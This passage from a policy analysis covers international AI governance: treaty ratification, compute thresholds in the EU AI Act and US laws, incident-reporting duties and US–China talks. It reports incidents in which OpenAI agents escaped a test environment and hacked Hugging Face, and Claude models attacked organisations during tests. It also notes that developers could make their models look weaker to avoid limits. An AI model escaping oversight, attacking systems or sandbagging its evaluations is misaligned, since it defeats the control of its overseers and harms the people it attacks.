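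On 28 October 2026, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second party to ratify the treaty, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). No other signatory had ratified it by late November, so it still needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. If all three arrived before the end of December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

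The EU's way of joining has made that threshold harder to reach. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, none of which has signed separately. Their joint ratification counts only once, and it does not count toward the required number of Council of Europe member states. Unless an EU country signs for itself, the two member-state ratifications still needed must come from the remaining Council of Europe members that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

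The United States remains a signatory but has not ratified the treaty, and Biden's executive order, which guided its negotiators, has been revoked. GPPi considers American ratification under Trump highly unlikely. That judgement rests on one interview with a participant in the talks, but it fits his administration's public hostility to global AI rules. The EU accepted weaker duties for companies partly to obtain an American signature, which lost most of its value when Trump took office less than five months later.

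The theories predicted that a government with a difficult legislature would win concessions and then be slow to ratify. The United States has done both, although an election did more than Congress to prevent ratification. By staying out, it also gives up a say in how the treaty develops. The first parties will adopt the rules of procedure for their regular conference by consensus, within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They could not easily remove the clause on companies that the United States obtained, but any party can apply the treaty's full duties to its own companies by changing its declaration.

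## Compute thresholds and how the numbers were settled

While the Strasbourg talks were still under way, the United States and the EU each used training compute to decide which AI models needed the closest attention. Training compute is measured in **FLOP**, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. The AI Act's threshold, agreed six weeks later, is 10²⁵, a tenth as much.

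### Why negotiators like to count arithmetic

A law with extra rules for the most capable models needs a way to identify them, and experts disagree about how to measure capability. Training compute is a workable substitute because, for about a decade, models trained with more of it had generally been more capable. A developer has to buy or rent its chips in advance, so it knows before training whether it will exceed the threshold, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also leaves out universities and small firms, which might otherwise lobby against the law.

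Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the run. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they might achieve 35 percent of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run would use about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

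10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model is above the European threshold but below the American one. The same chips would reach the European threshold after 33 days and the American one after 331 days.

The developer can check the figure using the model's size and the amount of training text. For the type of network behind most chatbots, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of the six are used to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 300 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ again.

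If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the 90-day run costs about $43 million. Reaching the European threshold costs about $16 million, and the American one about $160 million. A threshold therefore covers few firms only while compute is expensive, and the European one already covers companies far smaller than Google.

The EU and the US also count compute differently. The AI Act includes the compute a developer uses to improve a model before release, such as for fine-tuning and producing artificial training data. California's law, which uses the American number, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success) but does not mention artificial data. What gets counted can change how a model is classified. A model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its main training run and another 4 × 10²⁴ afterwards totals 1.2 × 10²⁵, just inside the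 EU's strict tier.

### The revolt over the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators in 2023 called foundation models. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes how the other institutions added them. While France chaired the Council in 2022, member governments agreed on some duties for general-purpose AI that customers might use for high-risk purposes. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for every foundation model, whatever its risk.

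The Council, the Parliament and the Commission settle most EU laws in **trilogues**, closed meetings of their negotiators. At the trilogue of 24 October 2023, they came close to a compromise that would impose strict rules only on the most powerful models. Spain, which then held the Council's presidency and negotiated for the governments, presented a draft on 5 November. The draft would require every developer of a foundation model to document the model's performance and limits and show that it respected copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The governments wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Parliament considered the definition too important to leave to the Commission and wanted it in the Act.

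The plan failed at a working meeting on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy turned against any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have put the Act's chances at 10 percent at most as he left the room, but five days later he thought they were 50 percent.

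On 18 November Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, it proposed that developers follow a code of conduct, publish technical information about their models, and face sanctions only after repeated breaches. The three governments argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications. Rinke's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* reports that they opposed "un-tested norms" for the models themselves.

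That argument works quite well for a bank that uses AI to assess loans, since the bank knows its customers and can test the system on them. It works less well when the flaw is in the underlying model, which the bank cannot properly inspect or repair. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) objected that the joint paper would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to the thousands of firms and public agencies that use their models.

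The start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied for this change of course because they feared that strict rules would hold them back against American and Chinese rivals. Although the Spanish plan would have burdened mostly non-European companies, a start-up catching up with them would have entered the strict tier just as it became competitive. The dates also suggest that producer interests mattered, since the French presidency had extended the rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, before Mistral was founded in April 2023. This evidence is not conclusive, because a presidency is supposed to broker a compromise and may not show what its own government wants.

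The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept the two tiers but replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", relied on non-binding codes of practice and did not mention sanctions. Computing power would initially determine whether a model was treated as a systemic risk. Two days later the negotiators made this text the new basis for the talks.

Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that Parliament and the Council were still deadlocked on 27 November. Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct only alongside binding duties on testing and cybersecurity for models that posed systemic risks. They also suggested criteria that the EU could update as the technology changed. The Spanish presidency answered that it would not go beyond codes. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported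 that when the governments' ambassadors met on 1 December, France was still holding out for "regulated self-regulation" while others were more flexible, and that the presidency expected to win the three governments back.

The last trilogue began on 6 December and produced a deal late on 8 December. Under the deal, all developers of general-purpose models would have binding duties, and those whose models posed systemic risks would have more. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although the developer may argue that it does not. President Macron criticised the deal within days, but on 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 governments endorsed the text.

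### Three large governments and the missing fourth

Germany has about 19 percent of the EU's population, France about 15 percent and Italy about 13 percent. Although they have about 47 percent together, they needed a fourth government to block the Act under the qualified-majority rule. If only these three had voted against it, the Act would still have passed, even though the other 24 governments represented about 53 percent of the population, short of the usual 65 percent. Even Malta, with about 0.1 percent of the population, could have been the fourth government, either by voting against the Act or by abstaining.

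The three needed only one small ally to block the law, so the presidency probably thought it safer to win them back than to try to outvote them. Governments are also reluctant to force a law on three of the largest members, whose authorities would have to help enforce it.

European elections were due in June 2024, and the negotiators thought they needed a deal by about February, or a new Parliament would have to take up the file. Without a deal, the Parliament risked losing the whole Act, including rules it cared about more than those on models. The three governments would have kept their companies free of EU rules on models, but those companies might eventually have faced 27 national laws. Neither side had a good outside option, which in Nash's formula leads to a compromise fairly close to an even split.

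| Question | France, Germany and Italy | Parliament | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for model developers | A code of conduct | Binding rules | Binding rules, stricter above the threshold |
| Sanctions | Only after repeated breaches | Not left to voluntary codes | Fines, but only from August 2026 |
| Role of codes | In place of legal duties | In addition to legal duties | A way to show compliance with legal duties |
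| Who defines the strict tier | No strict tier | Legislators, in the Act itself | Legislators, but the Commission can amend the number |

The Parliament won on the main question, since the three largest governments that had opposed any binding rules ended up with rules backed by fines, but the three gave up less than this suggests. The Commission said in December 2023 that the threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and no European company was then known to have trained a model that large. The duties took effect in August 2025 and the fines a year later, so developers did get a first year without sanctions. Developers also got their code of practice, drafted by independent experts whom the Commission appointed. The Commission published it in July 2025, and Mistral signed it but Meta refused.

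The Commission gained most in the long run. It can place a model below the threshold in the strict tier if the model's capabilities or reach warrant it. It can also change the threshold through a **delegated act**, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Parliament needs a majority of its members to object, and the Council needs 20 of the 27 governments, representing 65 percent of the EU population. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy were one government short of blocking the whole Act, but they would need 17 more governments to block a change to the threshold in the Council.

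This is moderately good evidence that supranational bodies matter. The Commission wrote the text that restarted the talks, and it gained powers that the three largest governments had not wanted it to have. But Biden's order had already counted compute three weeks earlier, and the Spanish presidency had already proposed letting the Commission define the strict tier. The result also depended on the voting rule and on the Parliament's refusal to accept codes alone. If the decision had required unanimity, any of those three governments could have insisted on its code of conduct.

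### Why the American number is ten times higher

Biden's order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³, because officials worried that even fairly small models of this kind could help someone design a dangerous virus. The threshold for computing clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take 100,000 of the chips in the worked example. All three thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department could replace them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its own rules.

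The 10²⁶ threshold remained in use after the order ended because state legislators adopted it. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that combined it with a minimum training cost of $100 million. He objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a less demanding law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which also uses 10²⁶ but applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site 机器之心. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois also has a law on the most advanced models.

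When the two thresholds were set, outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model in the world, between them at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's negotiators wanted to regulate the strongest models already on the market. Biden's officials chose a threshold above every model then known, so that companies would have to report on the next generation of models but not the current one.

Producer interests could explain much of the difference. A low threshold in Europe burdened mostly foreign companies, but in the United States it would have burdened American ones. Biden's legal position may also have mattered, because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for national defence. Under that law, requiring reports on future models was easier to defend than general supervision of products already on sale. Both explanations imply a higher American threshold, so we cannot tell from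 the number alone which mattered more.

### What Anthropic's figures mean for the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better training methods. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without a single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

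A fixed compute threshold can quickly stop covering models of a given capability. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third each year. A model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year would need 10²⁶ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after, well below the American threshold but still above the European one.

Compute still matters a great deal, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. But developers spend much of it on experiments, generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so the size of a single training run is a poor guide to what a company can do.

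The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to count. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much the company used, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Laboratories keep the figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside. A regulator has to trust the developer's own count or inspect its records.

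McCandlish added that because the rules relied on the 10²⁶ threshold, they did not cover an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked the site. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

These figures are easy to exaggerate. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, one contributor feared that they undermined most proposals for international agreements based on monitoring compute. Another, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that a claim about "most" models leaves open that the strongest ones used more. He guessed that one of Anthropic's strongest models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods could match it with 10²⁶. If this outsider's guess is roughly right, a threshold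 of 10²⁶ is only now beginning to miss the strongest models, and one of 10²⁵ should catch them for some time yet.

### Lower lines, capability tests and company size

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that American rules should cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, provided they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic's training is more efficient. The revenue and spending condition would still exempt small competitors.

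Four hypothetical developers show how the rules differ. Two are start-ups that each earn $50 million a year and spend less than $1 billion on research and development, and two are large companies that each earn $5 billion a year.

| Developer | Largest training run | AI Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Strict tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Large company | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Strict tier | Not covered | Covered |
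| Start-up | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Strict tier | Covered, lighter duties | Not covered |
| Large company | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Strict tier | Covered, full duties | Covered |

Anthropic's proposal is stricter than SB 53 for large companies and looser for a start-up that makes one very large model. This suits a regulator worried mainly about the leading laboratories, or a government that wants new competitors to grow. It would be a mistake if a small company could build something dangerous with one well-funded training run.

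Testing capability directly would address the source of the problem. Anthropic suggests that governments may eventually need such a test, because the compute needed for dangerous models may keep falling. The US federal government has already chosen this approach for its voluntary reviews. Under Trump's June 2026 order, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it reaches certain benchmarks. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that officials had yet to write these benchmarks and may keep them classified. Another firm, HSF Kramer (2026), doubts that the reviews are really voluntary, because the government can threaten companies with export controls.

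Any single measure of capability has gaps. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 versus 0.902), yet o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of a general capability index (149 versus 137). A limit set between the two losses would have restricted GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Developers could also easily make their loss look worse, since customers do not pay for it. Making a model do badly on practical tests is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or cheat.

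Regulating the company avoids having to classify each model. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require full licensing only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending. Some proposals measure all of a company's compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every chip-hour by purpose, which would show how much compute goes into making models more capable and how much into serving customers.

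California may move in the same direction. A panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, interprets the recommendations as also letting the state cap that compute. None of this is law yet. A company-wide measure would cover a laboratory that makes many small runs, but a regulator would need access to far more of the company's business to verify it.

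### No number shared by the great powers

No two of the United States, China and the EU appear to have agreed on a compute threshold. Neither the Council of Europe treaty nor the G7's October 2023 code of conduct contains one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, but they named no figure, and China did not sign.

American officials have come closer to using a compute threshold against China than to agreeing on one with it. In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department used 10²⁶ training operations as part of its test for which unpublished models would need an export licence. Trump's officials abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

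The theories suggest that agreement is lacking partly because compute thresholds do not create the pressure for a common rule that Krasner found in telecommunications. Any model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also above the European one of 10²⁵, so a developer that follows both sets of rules can sell in both places. A common number would save companies some paperwork, but trade does not depend on it.

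The threshold also affects which country's companies bear most of the burden. American laboratories have more chips than Chinese ones, so a high threshold would cover mostly American models, and a lower one would bring in more Chinese developers. The United States would therefore gain from a low threshold if the treaty were properly enforced, and from a high threshold or none if it were not. China has the opposite interest, and has shown no wish to let foreigners inspect its laboratories.

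Limits on training are getting harder to enforce as training requires fewer chips. A government can verify a limit by watching large clusters of chips, but if a dangerous model needs fewer chips, a rival can train it in a smaller, less visible place. Fearon's argument implies that governments will not bargain seriously over a limit they cannot verify, and proposals for a limit between the United States and China soon run into this problem.

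The United States may not need China's agreement to regulate AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the United States could regulate alone and probably keep its lead. This weakens the claim that regulation would let China take the lead, but it also means the United States has less to gain from a treaty.

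Of the EU, China and the United States, only the EU has a binding compute threshold for its whole market. China's 2023 rules on generative AI depend on whether a company offers a service to the public, and the United States has had no federal compute threshold since Trump revoked Biden's order. California's law comes closest to an American threshold, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way the state implements it to affect AI governance in other countries. But only the federal government, not California, can conclude a treaty with China or the EU, and if federal benchmarks stay classified, other governments will not be able to write the same test into their laws.

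## Duties to report on models and incidents

Most of the extra rules for developers above a compute threshold require them to report information. Governments ask about a model's design, training and security, how the company tested it, and what has gone wrong with it. A company may have to report to its own government, a foreign one, or both.

### Why governments want reports but hesitate to share them

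Officials ask for reports because companies know much more about their models than outsiders do. These reports can also help other countries. If one laboratory's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escape a test environment, agents at a laboratory abroad may find the same way out, and a quick warning could prevent that.

Sharing reports can expose trade secrets and security flaws, and test results show a rival government how capable a model is. Under the EU's code of practice, for example, developers may have to describe new designs that use computing power much more efficiently.

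Suppose a government gains 3 from receiving a report on a model's capabilities and loses 2 by sending one. Two governments that exchange reports each gain 1, but each would do better to receive a report and send nothing, so neither will send one unless it can punish the other for cheating. A government that warns another about a shared fault might lose only 1 by doing so and gain 2 from preventing an accident abroad, because the damage could cross the border. It would then gain 1 overall even if it got nothing back. Governments should therefore find it easier to exchange warnings about accidents than details of models.

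### Washington's rule and the state laws that followed

Biden's 2023 order required companies that were training or planning to train a model above a set threshold to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The department began enforcing this duty in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act, which punishes wilful refusal with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In September 2024 it proposed making the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked the order before the proposal became final. The order included no general duty to report accidents.

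Under California's SB 53, by contrast, large developers publish most of their safety information, and the state receives reports mainly when something goes wrong. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

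The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control or a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face would therefore probably have fallen outside the loss-of-control category even if the models had exceeded the law's compute threshold. Deceiving the developer to evade its controls can also count, only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

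New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York and California both keep the reports within state government by default, although California's officials may pass them to the federal government.

Since August 2023, China has required companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. This requirement gives the Chinese government information about foreign models only when their developers offer them in China.

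### The EU's duties and deadlines

All developers of general-purpose models on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage, calls for incident reports "without undue delay".

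The code of practice turns that phrase into specific deadlines. They appear in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, reproduces. From the time a company learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

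Suppose a developer learns on 1 July that its agents have broken into another company's computers. It must send a first report by 6 July and update it at least every four weeks, so by 3 August and 31 August. If it resolves the incident on 1 September, the final report is due by 31 October and must include an analysis of the cause. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this principle with the EU's rules on personal data breaches but doubts it will hold in practice.

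Developers must also give the Commission a report on each model by the time they release it, including its risk assessment and any available findings from outside testers. They may redact the report only where a national security law that applies to them requires it. This exception could be very important for American companies, because their government could classify test results and so keep them from the Commission.

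Companies that refuse to sign the code must prove in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, plus xAI for the safety chapter only. The leading Chinese developers have not signed. Not all signatories have a model with systemic risk, and the experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only five to 15 companies.

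### Sixty voluntary reports

The G7 governments adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. They later asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring it, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025, and its first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page.

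By the end of November 2026 the OECD register held 60 reports from about 44 organisations, and 16 of the first 25 organisations had reported again. The participants included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. No Chinese organisation had reported. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use a new version of the framework, according to the OECD (2026). Mistral was among them but had no report on the register six months later.

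The OECD publishes whatever an organisation submits, without checking it, and tells organisations to leave out anything confidential. The reports are therefore useful for comparing how companies describe their practices, but governments cannot rely on them to learn about a dangerous flaw. The OECD scheme is the only one that governments set up together, and it requires the least of companies.

| Scheme | Who reports | What | When | To whom | Maximum penalty |
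|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023–25 | Companies training or planning models above the threshold | Training plans, security, test results | Ongoing; quarterly reports proposed | Commerce Department | $10,000 or a year in prison |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Model reports and serious incidents | By release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | The Commission; for incidents, also national authorities where applicable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
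| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above the threshold | Critical safety incidents; large developers also report on risks from internal use | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of models above the threshold | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
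| Hiroshima framework | Any organisation that volunteers | How it manages risks | At any time, with annual updates | The public, through the OECD | None |

### How the wording travelled

The European deadlines came mostly from older European law. The limits of two, ten and 15 days match those in the AI Act's section on high-risk systems, which resemble the EU's 2017 rules for faulty medical devices. The experts who drafted the code added the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, which is the one that fits agents escaping from tests.

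California and New York copied reporting rules from Washington and then from each other, without any outside government having to persuade them. California kept Biden's compute threshold but replaced the private reports on testing with public ones. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025, and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents stayed in the final law after months of bargaining with Governor Kathy Hochul. The rest of that law closely follows California's, and Hochul said the two states had created a common benchmark.

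Companies also carried the idea of a safety framework from one scheme to another. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. At the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks. The EU code and SB 53 then both required a written safety framework. A developer that sells in both the EU and California can use much of the same material for each, which helps to explain why large companies accepted the requirement. Governments had little to bargain over because the leading companies were already doing roughly what the rules required.

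The EU may have had some influence beyond Europe. When the code appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it might indicate the norms shaping global expectations of developers. California passed its law two months later but defines an incident quite differently. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it to the EU within five days but would probably have no duty to tell California. The two sets of rules are most alike on safety frameworks, where companies had already established the practice, and much less alike on incidents.

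Governments have done little to share the reports with each other. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but does not require it to. The chairs of the group that wrote the safety chapter wanted the Commission to bring what it learned to international talks, while respecting trade secrets. For now, the EU gets information about American models because the companies want to sell in Europe. It did not need a treaty with the United States, which would have been the stronger party in negotiations because of its share of the AI market.

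### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model itself or with outside experts. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Office's access can extend to the model's weights, source code and everything the company's employees can see. It can also order the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

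Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to require safety measures, restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. In urgent cases, if it finds an apparent breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies only to companies with turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to companies that give incomplete or misleading answers.

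A ban would usually cost a company more than a fine. A developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion, €3 billion of them in the EU, would risk a fine of up to €600 million but would lose €3 billion a year in sales if it had to leave the EU. But European customers would also lose the model, which makes the threat of a ban less credible.

Staffing also limits what the Commission can do. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. Central enforcement still has an advantage over the way the EU enforces its data protection law, through 27 national authorities that move at different speeds.

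### The questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said both companies had told them before going public. So the companies reported at least some incidents before the Commission could fine them for not doing so.

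The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, outside testing and monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said several Chinese companies also received requests, according to a Bulgarian news report, Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*.

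In October the Commission turned its attention to AI agents that had left their test environments, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the rules' first enforcement test. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI more specific questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty cannot solve that problem, since the deadlines begin only when a company learns of an incident.

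On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission had not yet opened a formal case, and a spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

A case would probably depend on whether the Act applies to models under test, since it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the incidents outside the law. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, answered that the Act begins to apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Recital 115 gives the Commission some support because it refers to incidents arising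 from a model's "development or use". But a recital cannot override the exemption, which is in the Act's binding text. The Commission's position would be stronger for any model that was already on the market when it escaped.

### How independent is the Commission?

The Commission can open a case, fine a company or restrict a model without a vote by the member governments. If the EU's courts accept its reading of the research exemption, its powers will extend further into laboratories than the Act's wording clearly allows. This is how neofunctionalists expect a supranational body to gain influence.

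However, the EU's governments chose to delegate these powers and have had a chance to reconsider. When they amended the AI Act in 2026, they left the Commission's powers over models intact and gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. A committee of national officials also approved its procedures for evaluations and fines. The companies under scrutiny are American, so European governments have much less to lose from a case against them than from one against Mistral. There is no sign so far that most governments oppose the investigations or have tried and failed to stop them. The episode is therefore good evidence that the EU can constrain American companies without Washington's consent, but weak evidence that the Commission can defy its own member states.

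The American government can put pressure on the EU over enforcement of its technology laws. Trump has accused the EU of using these laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the investigations to add to the tension. In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner closely associated with that law, from entering the country and threatened measures against European service companies.

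Retaliation could work without any member government having a formal veto. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so its president would have to weigh a fine on OpenAI against tariffs on European exporters. Governments whose exporters were at risk could press her to settle. The Act makes settling fairly easy, because the Commission can accept a company's promises to reduce a systemic risk, make them binding and close the matter. The threat of retaliation did not stop the X case, but it took almost two years from opening to fine. At the same pace, a case that began in December 2026 would end in late 2028, which would give Washington and European governments plenty of time to apply pressure.

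## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China negotiate directly over AI, and each government publishes its own account of what the two presidents agreed. Between November 2024 and November 2026, the two sides agreed on broad statements about human control, a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They did not agree to limit AI development.

### From nuclear weapons to "super intelligence"

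In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in much the same words. The agreement required little change from either government, since neither had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine, and it included no inspections. Officials from the two countries had also met in Geneva that May to discuss AI, but TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation followed.

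Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI company. But the two governments also had a new common worry after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public to keep hackers from exploiting it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors.

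According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials saw another benefit, arguing that Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities from safety talks. China could learn the same things about the United States, which gives both sides a reason to be guarded.

The first session took place in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington days later, and the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

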